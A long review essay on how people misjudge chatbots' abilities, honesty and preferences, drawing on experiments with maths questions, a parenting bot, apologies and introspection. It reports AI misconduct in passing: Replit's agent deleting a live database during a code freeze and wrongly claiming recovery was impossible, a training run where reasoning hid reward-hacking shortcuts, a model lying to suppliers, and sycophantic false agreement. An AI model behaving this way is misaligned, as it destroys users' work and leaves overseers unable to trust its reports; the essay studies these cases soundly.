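Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, meaning the assumption that whatever predicts a person's performance also predicts an AI system's. People can also project their own preferences onto a chatbot, but here the projection concerns difficulty. It can be partial:

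perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

When λ is 1, people assume that a task is exactly as hard for an AI as it is for them, and when λ is 0, they judge it by its actual difficulty for the AI.

### A school mathematics test

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed to know how hard each task was for people. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Many of the questions were not available online, so they were less likely to be in ChatGPT's training data. Adults answered 67% correctly on average, and the researchers defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. It got about one question in five wrong at every level of difficulty, including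 the questions that adults almost always got right.

The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of these questions each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accurate estimates. The average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and only about 65% of the hardest, when the true figure was around 80% for both. Participants thought it was better than an ordinary person at every level of difficulty, but they still assumed it would do worse on the questions that people find hard.

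Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their answers fell more steeply, from about 85% on the easiest questions to 30% on the hardest. Dreyfuss and Raux then looked at the tenth of this group who rated other people's mathematics most highly. Those people's estimates fell at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT, which suggests that people thought of ChatGPT roughly as someone very good at mathematics. The comparison is loose, though, because selecting people who gave high answers throughout itself tends to flatten the slope.

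The same experiment tested how people change their minds. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, and then estimated again. As the Ability Model predicts, a failure lowered their estimates more if the other question was easy, and a success raised them more if that question was hard.

However, the effect of failures was fairly small. The researchers' figures imply that failing an easy question lowered the estimate for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, compared with about 11 points when participants were judging a person. The difference between hard and easy questions was larger for successes, at about 13 points for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one task to similar ones. Participants always had to predict performance on a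 hard question, so success on another hard question was especially relevant.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can keep people from discovering a system's real strengths by using it. Someone who finds that an AI beats people at hard problems will conclude that it is more able than people and must beat them at easy problems too. Someone who starts with a low opinion of the AI will not use it, and so will never see evidence that the opinion is wrong. In their mathematical model, a person who projects completely never settles on using the AI for just one kind of task, even when that would be best.

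They tested this in 2024 with the same mathematics questions. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, either to a random person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People were right 78% of the time on the grade-school problems but only 23% of the time on the high-school problems, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each kind, this time for more money.

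For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan. It had a human-like logo, its sample answers appeared on the screen as if someone were typing, and the instructions used the active voice to describe what it did. The other 58 were given the same AI, presented as a "black box" without human touches. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

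This kind of over-adoption did little harm. Giving the AI all 20 final problems would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Refusing to use the AI at all would produce only 10.1, so in this setting underestimating it could lead to far fewer correct answers than overestimating it.

Dreyfuss and Raux had already run the experiment with a larger sample of 309 people. Over-adoption was lower in the black-box group there too, but that group was no more likely to choose the best policy. The researchers concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems by school level when they repeated the experiment. They report evidence for this explanation, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The two presentations also differed in several ways, which limits what the experiment can show about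 whether human likeness caused the difference.

### A parenting chatbot's mistakes

People also judge a wrong answer by how understandable the mistake is. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey generated a set of questions and answers from parenting books and articles, and the site's staff checked them. When a parent asks a question, Dewey finds the closest match in this set and displays its answer. Its usual mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither reply helps, but a person could more easily have misunderstood the question in a way that led to the first.

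The researchers collected pairs of real conversations like these, in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. In the main experiment, 905 people, mostly current or expecting parents, read three helpful conversations and then two useless ones. Half of the participants saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones. People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones, and their trust in it fell 75% more.

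At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. In the next three weeks, 3.3% (about 15 people) and 1.3% (about 6 people) used it, respectively. Because so few people used Dewey, the evidence about use is much weaker than the evidence about opinions.

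These parents were less clearly mistaken than the participants in the mathematics experiments. Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so an odd mismatch did not mean that Dewey was bad overall. But the parents had read only five conversations and did not know how Dewey found its answers. They might have reacted the same way to a search engine that returned baby food when they searched for car seats.

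Dreyfuss and Raux allow that human projection may not be an error. A new user knows very little about what a system learned in training, so human performance may be a sensible first guess at how the system will do. Learning about each task separately avoids assuming a false pattern but may take much longer. Which method works better depends on how closely the system's successes follow what people find easy or hard.

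### From one subject to another

The mathematics questions covered one field, but chatbot users often move between fields. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise across 79 sets of test questions, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. In each example, a participant estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then change the estimate.

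For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how an LLM answered one did not change people's estimates for the other. To find pairs where it did, the researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and used its predictions to choose more of the questions. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to affect what people expected on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. Across 10,000 pairs, the model predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, the same asymmetry that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colours hardly affected expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to affect them.

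Such generalisations can go wrong in ways that would be strange in a person. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which positions three football players had swapped, but made a mistake on an almost identical problem about the same players.

Because people choose what to ask, a more capable model can give worse results in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the first model soon learns to ask it only arithmetic questions, and gets no wrong answers. A user of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

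The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing each model's answers with predictions of what users would expect. When they counted misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt equally, GPT-4 matched those expectations best of the eight. When they treated misplaced confidence as far more harmful, as it would be in medicine, GPT-4 came last. But these last scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also came from a model of people's beliefs, and nobody in the study decided what to use GPT-4 for. The imagined example shows convincingly that a better model could mislead people more, but the evidence that GPT-4 did so is weak.

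### Why a long explanation sounds right

Users also judge individual answers by how the chatbot presents them. When people talk to each other, a detailed explanation is a reasonable sign of knowledge, because someone who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say. But a chatbot can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared users' confidence in an LLM's answers with confidence measured from the model. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". The 301 participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was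 right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

One of the two things the researchers examined was calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they are 80% confident in will be right. Participants were badly calibrated, mostly because they were too confident in the multiple-choice answers. The models' own confidence was considerably closer to their accuracy.

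The other was discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were compared at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which of their answers were doubtful, but their normal explanations conveyed little of this to users.

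To test the effect of length, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write long explanations, short ones, or only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the reason is that a model first chose its answer and then explained it in response to a separate request, so the explanation would usually argue for the answer even if it was wrong.

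Participants did become less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and when the researchers considered only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them didn't know the subjects. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one, although outside an experiment they could look it up.

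The amount of overconfidence in this study may not be typical. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. Someone used to better answers from chatbots would overestimate their accuracy on these questions.

A user could also ask the chatbot whether it can do something, as she might ask a colleague. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that LLMs were overconfident when they predicted which tasks they could solve. They remained overconfident after repeated failures, although some, especially Claude models, became much less so. A model's confidence in a particular answer can be informative even when its predictions about its abilities are too optimistic.

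### How uneven current models are

All the models in these experiments are now old. ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024. People may misjudge current models by quite different amounts. If newer models reliably solved everything that people find easy, users would rarely see the kinds of failures that misled people in these experiments.

Current models come close to answering easy questions reliably, but don't yet do so. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The study also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether a model succeeded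 consistently across repeated tries and variants. By this standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and one of the other models scored 18.6%.

Part of the drop comes from the stricter standard. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. But the result still matters to a user, because she would not expect a person who has counted some mugs correctly to get a similar picture wrong a minute later. She would treat one correct count as proof of a lasting ability in a person, but she may need to see several from a chatbot before drawing the same conclusion.

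Kelly and colleagues also designed the exam to expose failures. They began each family with a question that at least one of five recent models had failed, and kept only those where a failure would seem absurd. Models therefore look less reliable on the exam than they would on ordinary easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score for consistency, 92.4%, went to a rival of Google, the company that made the exam.

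Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. This unevenness makes it easy to underestimate a model. Someone who sees a model miscount coffee mugs might wrongly conclude that it can't be much use in mathematics. According to the same paper, AI has recently helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

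Results from school exams suggest that models' success still does not follow human difficulty. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese exams by students' average marks and compared this ranking with one based on each of eight models' marks. The link between the two rankings was weak or absent for every model, and never statistically significant. Students found the 2025 mathematics exam the hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but the model Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. Anyone who predicted its results from the students' would have expected this to be its worst exam. However, 18 exams is a small sample, and comparing whole exams may hide a pattern among individual questions.

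A model can also have one ability but lack another that would accompany it in a person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses what Mancoridis and colleagues call "potemkin understanding". For example, a model may define "metaphor" correctly but fail to recognise metaphors in a text, which anyone who understood the definition would find easy. The paper warns researchers against inferring one ability from the other, so this mistake is not limited to naive users.

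*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation for such surprises. It argues that current AI systems lack some of the processes behind human performance, including much of the self-monitoring that leads a student to work harder after a poor mark. The paper concludes that intuitions based on people are a bad guide to how AI will do on a new task. This is an argument about causes, and the paper's examples do not measure how often users go wrong.

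Users need to find out where a system is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if its weak spots are difficult to find. It cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar. Experience with the tasks where AI helped gave the consultants little warning about the others.

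### Newer experiments with users

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran the recent experiment closest to Dreyfuss and Raux's work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people made diagrams and could choose whether to use an AI. The researchers introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of the AI's output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when it made more errors. Contrary to what Dreyfuss and Raux would predict, errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers.

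The two sets of results can be reconciled. Dreyfuss and Raux measured beliefs, which fell only about 5 points more when the AI failed an easy task than when it failed a hard one. That difference might not change whether someone uses an AI, or might be too small to detect in this experiment. The tasks were also very different. People can see what is wrong with a diagram, so they may not need to guess at the AI's general ability. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that embarrassing mistakes always drive users away.

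In another experiment, reported in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people greatly overestimated how much time an AI would save them. They expected to save 68.5 seconds per task on average, but the AI saved them about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. They may have judged the AI's abilities correctly but underestimated how long it takes to write a request and read the reply.

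The researchers also asked what would happen if the help came from another participant, described as highly intelligent. People expected the AI to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks but the intelligent person to speed up only 5. The two numbers should have been much closer if people had pictured the AI as a clever human helper, so their high expectations of it seem to have come at least partly from their ideas about computers.

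## Mistakes about whether a chatbot is honest

The woman in the museum exchange learned from the apology that "Monday" was wrong, but she also concluded that the chatbot had made an honest mistake, was sorry, and would check its facts next time. These conclusions are about its sincerity, which people judge differently from ability.

Philosophers of language link each kind of utterance to a state of mind. A statement expresses a belief, an apology expresses regret, and a promise expresses an intention. In the 1960s John Searle called this link the sincerity condition. This link is why it sounds absurd to say "The museum is closed on Mondays, but I don't believe it" or "I promise to check, but I don't intend to". Someone who lacks the matching state can still apologise or promise, but not sincerely. Listeners can't see the state, so they normally assume it is there until something makes them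 doubt it.

*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis from Radboud University, describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel that shows how strong this assumption is. Participants asked someone they believed was a therapist yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and commented on each answer before asking the next question. The answers were random, but participants treated them as considered replies and often said they understood what the therapist meant.

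### What an apology is evidence of

How strongly an apology suggests remorse depends on how often people apologise without feeling any. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a friend who has let her down is remorseful. Suppose also that remorseful people apologise 60% of the time, and others apologise 10% of the time, out of politeness or to end the conversation. By Bayes' rule, his apology raises the chance that he is remorseful to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 86%.

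Now suppose a chatbot apologises in reply to 95% of complaints, whatever its internal state. The same calculation gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.475), which is 50%, the same as her starting estimate.

| Who apologises | Apologises if remorseful | Apologises if not | Chance of remorse after an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| A chatbot that nearly always apologises | 95% | 95% | 50% |
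| A chatbot that apologises a little less without remorse | 95% | 80% | 54% |

These numbers are invented, and they don't depend on chatbots being incapable of remorse. If a chatbot felt remorse after half of its mistakes, she still couldn't tell from its apologies which half. She would be misled only if she applied her friend's figures to the chatbot.

The same reasoning applies to whether a correction is right, which is easier to check than remorse. Erdal recounts a test in which Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It said no, which is wrong. When they asked if it was sure, it apologised, said it had misspoken, and answered that 9791 is prime. When they asked again, it apologised and went back to the wrong answer. The chatbot apologised both when it corrected its mistake and when it repeated it, so a user could not have used the apologies to tell which answer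 was right.

Newer chatbots may apologise less. Anthropic, for example, instructs Claude to take responsibility for its mistakes without excessive apology. But a lower rate alone would not make an apology better evidence of the state that the user infers from it. The chatbot would also have to apologise more often when it had that state than when it did not.

### Apologies and promises in real conversations

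Erdal searched nearly a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, recorded between April 2023 and April 2024. He found 24 in which a user kept returning to an error, and analysed six closely. He found 19 of the 24 by looking for replies that began with apologies, so his sample shows what can follow an apology but not how often chatbots apologise.

One user asked a chatbot for a paragraph about a Canadian court case in which a patient, Nancy B., won the right to have her respirator disconnected. The chatbot wrote that she had been sterilised without her consent. When the user asked again in a new conversation, it described her as a 17-year-old whose parents refused to let her have blood transfusions. The user said that the case concerned the right to withdraw care, and the chatbot apologised, agreed, and described a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband wanted to let her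 die. When the user replied that Nancy B. had made the choice herself, the chatbot apologised again, said "You are correct", and wrote that she had been in a coma and unable to decide.

A person who said "you are correct" and then contradicted the correction would seem confused or rude. The chatbot's agreement may partly reflect sycophancy, but it did not show that the chatbot had incorporated the correction. The user then pasted about 175 words from a reliable source. The chatbot paraphrased them accurately, but in its next paragraph it claimed that Nancy B.'s parents had disagreed with her. According to the pasted text, her family had come to accept her wish.

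This time the user did not complain and only asked for a version that left out the family. The chatbot wrote one and did not apologise. Erdal concludes that a chatbot's apologies mirror how users phrase their messages. One conversation cannot establish this for chatbots generally, but the comparison is good because the same model made similar errors on the same topic and apologised only when the user called them errors.

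Another user asked for a link to laptop drivers and received three dead links in a row. After the last one, the user wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot apologised and promised to do its best with any future questions. A friend's promise is worth something because the friend will remember it and could lose your trust by breaking it. On this website, closing the browser tab made the conversation permanently unavailable, so the promise could not carry over to a later conversation.

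*Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) argues that conversation leads people to give chatbots social roles that their technical abilities do not justify, which can produce unwarranted trust. However, the users in Erdal's thesis were not simply misled. The one with the laptop called the chatbot a "robot" and "mister" in the same message. The one writing about Nancy B. thanked it, but also returned to the corrected conversation eleven hours later instead of starting a new one, which suggests they understood fairly well where the corrections were stored. Erdal could not ask these users what they believed.

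### Why it did what it did

People expect others to be able to explain their own actions. When the chatbot sent the third dead link, it said the link seemed to have changed "since I last checked". A shop assistant who said this would be describing a real visit to the page. The chatbot had never visited it, according to Erdal, and had no record of why it had produced the link.

A false explanation can do more harm when the system can act. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with thousands of entries during a "code freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's account, in which it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", "panicked", and violated Lemkin's trust.

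Lemkin also wanted to know whether he could recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called this impossible and said it had destroyed every version. He tried it anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options.

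The agent's confession sounded candid, but that was no evidence that the agent had correct information about Replit's recovery system. An employee who panics and then confesses to the worst is probably telling the truth, because people seldom exaggerate the damage they have done. If Lemkin had applied the same reasoning to the agent and acted on it, he would have given up a database that he could still recover.

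"Panicked" is also a poor guide to preventing a repeat. A manager might reassure a panicky employee or give him less stressful work. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system, and building a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit the damage whether or not the agent experienced anything like panic.

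Users can also prompt a confession by suggesting one. In another of Erdal's conversations, someone who had received several useless download links asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot said that they were and apologised for misleading the user, who answered "Dick move dude" and left. Erdal argues that the confession made a series of errors look like deliberate deception. But the confession was at least partly true. The links were invented, and the user had begun by instructing the chatbot to play a character who makes up answers. The user's inference that the chatbot had planned to deceive them lacks support.

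### Reasoning on the screen

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users part of it. This reasoning reads like private thought, and people tend to consider a diary more candid than a public statement. A user who doubts a chatbot's apology might therefore still trust its reasoning.

A chatbot's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on LLMs, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answers in their questions. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option, and the models then favoured that option.

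People make a similar mistake about their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. A user who takes a chatbot's reasoning as a complete record of how it reached its answer therefore expects it to explain itself better than people can.

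Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google studied this in a small training run that was not part of any released model and that put pressure on the reasoning as well as the answers. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

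Anyone judging only by the wording would have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the change. A person who stopped mentioning shortcuts after being punished for it would probably be hiding them. Google's figures do not show whether the model did anything like hiding them, or whether training only made certain words less likely.

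The written reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of the run. Researchers who monitor AI systems use such reasoning to look for shortcuts, as one source of evidence among several. For an ordinary user, a mention of a shortcut is good evidence that the model took one, but an account that mentions none is only weak evidence that it didn't.

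### When self-reports are accurate

A chatbot can describe its inner workings fluently without having any access to them, so researchers can't find out whether it does have access just by talking to it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by putting something into the model for it to report.

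Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about a particular word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represented the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its internal activity, and asked whether it noticed one. In one example, the pattern came from text in capital letters, and the model reported something to do with loudness or shouting. When the model said it noticed something, the pattern had not yet affected its visible text, so it could not have worked this out by reading its own reply.

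Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The released versions of the models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. A report of an injected thought was therefore strong evidence of an injection, while a denial was only weak evidence against one. If Lindsey had injected a concept in half of all trials, and every failure had been a denial, a denial would have lowered the chance of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

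The success rate also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented details, such as the emotional reactions to the injection that it sometimes described. The experiment was not designed to check those reactions.

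Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the museum exchange because it tested whether a model can tell that it did not mean to say something. He forced an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the word appeared, it more often said the word was intentional. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as evidence that the model was consulting its earlier internal state, and not just judging whether the word fitted. In the examples, the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. A chatbot can therefore have some basis for saying "I didn't mean to say that" even when it makes up the explanation that follows.

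Later studies support part of this and raise questions about the rest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other researchers have reproduced the detection result in openly available models. It also discusses the objection, called causal bypassing, that an injection might produce a correct report without acting through the state being reported. Some work on open models suggests that they can detect something odd without identifying it, and then guess a common word such as "apple".

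*Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injected pattern before asking about it, so the conversation looked the same with or without an injection. Under some prompts, the model's answers still carried information about whether researchers had injected a concept and which one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred. Both studies make it harder to dismiss every self-report as imitation of human talk.

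Models may also have information about their own behaviour that outsiders lack. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But the overview describes the evidence for such privileged access as mixed.

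None of these experiments tested the chatbot's explanation to the woman that it had confused two museums. Explaining what caused an earlier answer is a different ability from noticing a strong artificial signal, and Lindsey mentions that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. On present evidence, the woman has little reason to believe this explanation, although some of what a chatbot reports about itself can be true.

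### Whether people think a machine can lie

Calling a false statement a lie normally implies that the speaker knew better and wanted to deceive. Users might not accuse machines of lying if they thought machines could do neither. Kneer (2021) tested this in an experiment comparing people's judgments of a human and a robot. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot had lied as that the human had. They also judged that the robot had intended to deceive, and blamed it about as much as the human.

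The result suggests that people apply the ordinary concept of lying to machines mostly unchanged. But participants were judging fictional cases, and they could say that a robot in a story meant to deceive someone without believing that real robots have intentions.

A later study by Andres Rosero and colleagues, reported by AIhub (2024), asked people about different kinds of robot deception. In one scenario a cleaning robot was secretly filming, and in another a shop robot pretended to be in pain. About half of those who read about the pretended pain called it unjustifiable. When participants found a deception unacceptable, they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners, especially when the robot had concealed what it could do.

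People can hold both a robot and its makers responsible, as they can an employee and a company, so the two studies' findings about blame don't necessarily conflict. The pretended pain is the closest of these cases to a chatbot's apology, since both display a feeling that may not be there. If users think about apologies in the same way, some will see remorse and others will see a company's decision. Neither study involved a chatbot or measured what people do after a machine misleads them in a real conversation.

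### Lying, error and indifference to truth

A liar believes that what they say is false, while someone who is mistaken believes the false thing they say. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for a third kind of talk, in which the speaker does not care whether what he says is true as long as it has the effect he wants. Erdal similarly argues that LLMs are unconcerned with truth and that their accuracy is "a happy accident".

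Shanahan and colleagues suggest that asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly helps to tell made-up answers, which vary, from mistaken ones, which stay the same. A lie can also be expected to serve some purpose.

Indifference to the truth best explains why the chatbot's account of Nancy B. changed four times. Lying is a poor explanation because the chatbot had nothing to gain from any of the versions. Lying also doesn't easily explain what Replit's agent said about the rollback. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it had done, but its claim that recovery was impossible made the damage look worse than it was. The claim could have been an error about how the product worked or a guess that fit a catastrophe.

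Deception is still the better prediction in some situations. A chatbot playing a dishonest character, or an agent with a goal that a false statement would advance, may mislead people just as a liar would. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers in a business simulation.

Calling chatbots indifferent to truth also goes too far as a general account. Erdal himself notes that developers reward factual accuracy in training, so a chatbot's correct answers are hardly accidental. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' own confidence was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which would be strange if truth made no difference to what happens inside them. Even the false versions of the Nancy B. case were all about consent to medical treatment in Canada, so the model seems to have got the general subject right and filled in the details.

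When a chatbot gives outdated information or repeats a common falsehood, the best guess is therefore that it made an error. Indifference to the truth is a better explanation when the reply calls for a specific detail that the model may not have, such as a link, a quotation or the cause of its last mistake.

On this evidence, the woman was probably right that the chatbot had not lied to her about the museum. But she would also expect an honest friend to say so if he did not know the closing day, and not to make up a reason for his mistake if he could not remember the real one. A chatbot can fail to say that it does not know, or make up a reason, without intending to deceive her.

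## Mistakes about what a chatbot wants

An honest adviser can give bad advice if his preferences differ from those of the person asking. A financial adviser who enjoys risk may sincerely recommend shares that would worry his client. People try to allow for this by working out what an adviser wants. They have to do the same with a chatbot when they let it choose a present, answer a landlord or book a flight.

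Users normally see only what a chatbot's persona says it wants, not what training rewarded, what the operator instructed or what benefits the company. Researchers can test users' expectations by asking users to predict what a chatbot will choose and comparing the predictions with its choices.

### Predicting a chatbot's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment run in January 2025 with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine choices for themselves, with small amounts of real money at stake. In one task they had 100 tokens, worth ten cents, and decided how many to give to another participant. In another they decided whether to cooperate with a stranger in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

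Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose in the same tasks on behalf of a human user. They could read the researchers' instructions to the chatbot, which described it as a helpful assistant to a busy user who might receive tokens depending on its answer. Participants predicted the chatbot's average answer over many attempts, and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of that average. They did not know that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

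To score the predictions, the researchers used a measure they call relative prediction accuracy:

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the participants' average prediction, Y is the model's average choice, and X is the participants' own average choice. The vertical bars mean the size of a difference, ignoring its sign. The score is 1 if the average prediction matches the model's average choice and 0 if it matches the participants' own. A prediction halfway between them scores 0.5.

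In the giving task, people gave away 27.3 tokens on average and predicted that the model would give 31.7, but it gave 48.9. The prediction was 17.2 tokens from the model's choice and only 4.4 from the human average, so the score is 1 − 17.2 / (17.2 + 4.4), or about 0.20. Participants expected the model to be slightly more generous than they were, but it gave away almost half of the user's money.

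This was the highest score in the nine tasks. The lowest was 0.08.

| Task | People's average choice | Average prediction | GPT-4o's average choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the other person receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
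| Number from 0 to 100, where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 |

Participants underestimated the model's generosity but greatly overestimated its willingness to cooperate. In every task, their predictions stayed close to what people chose. He et al. call this anthropomorphic projection. Assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for a chatbot is another form of human projection.

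But the score can make a prediction look better than it was. In the betting task, people bet 32 tokens and the model bet 12, so participants should have predicted less than their own average. They predicted 36, which was even further from the model's bet, but the formula still gives them 0.15 because it ignores the direction of the difference. In the other eight tasks, the average prediction moved from the human choice towards the model's.

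The researchers also gave the tasks to three other models of the same generation, with very different results. In the giving task, GPT-4o mini gave 31 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o mini, and a moderate guess was reasonable because participants did not know which model they were predicting. But across the nine tasks and these three models, the average prediction was closer to the model's choice than to the human one in only 5 of 27 comparisons.

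The main test therefore covers only one model, which is now old, and even other models from the same period behaved differently. He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models' choices may be closer to what people expect.

### Expecting it to choose as oneself would

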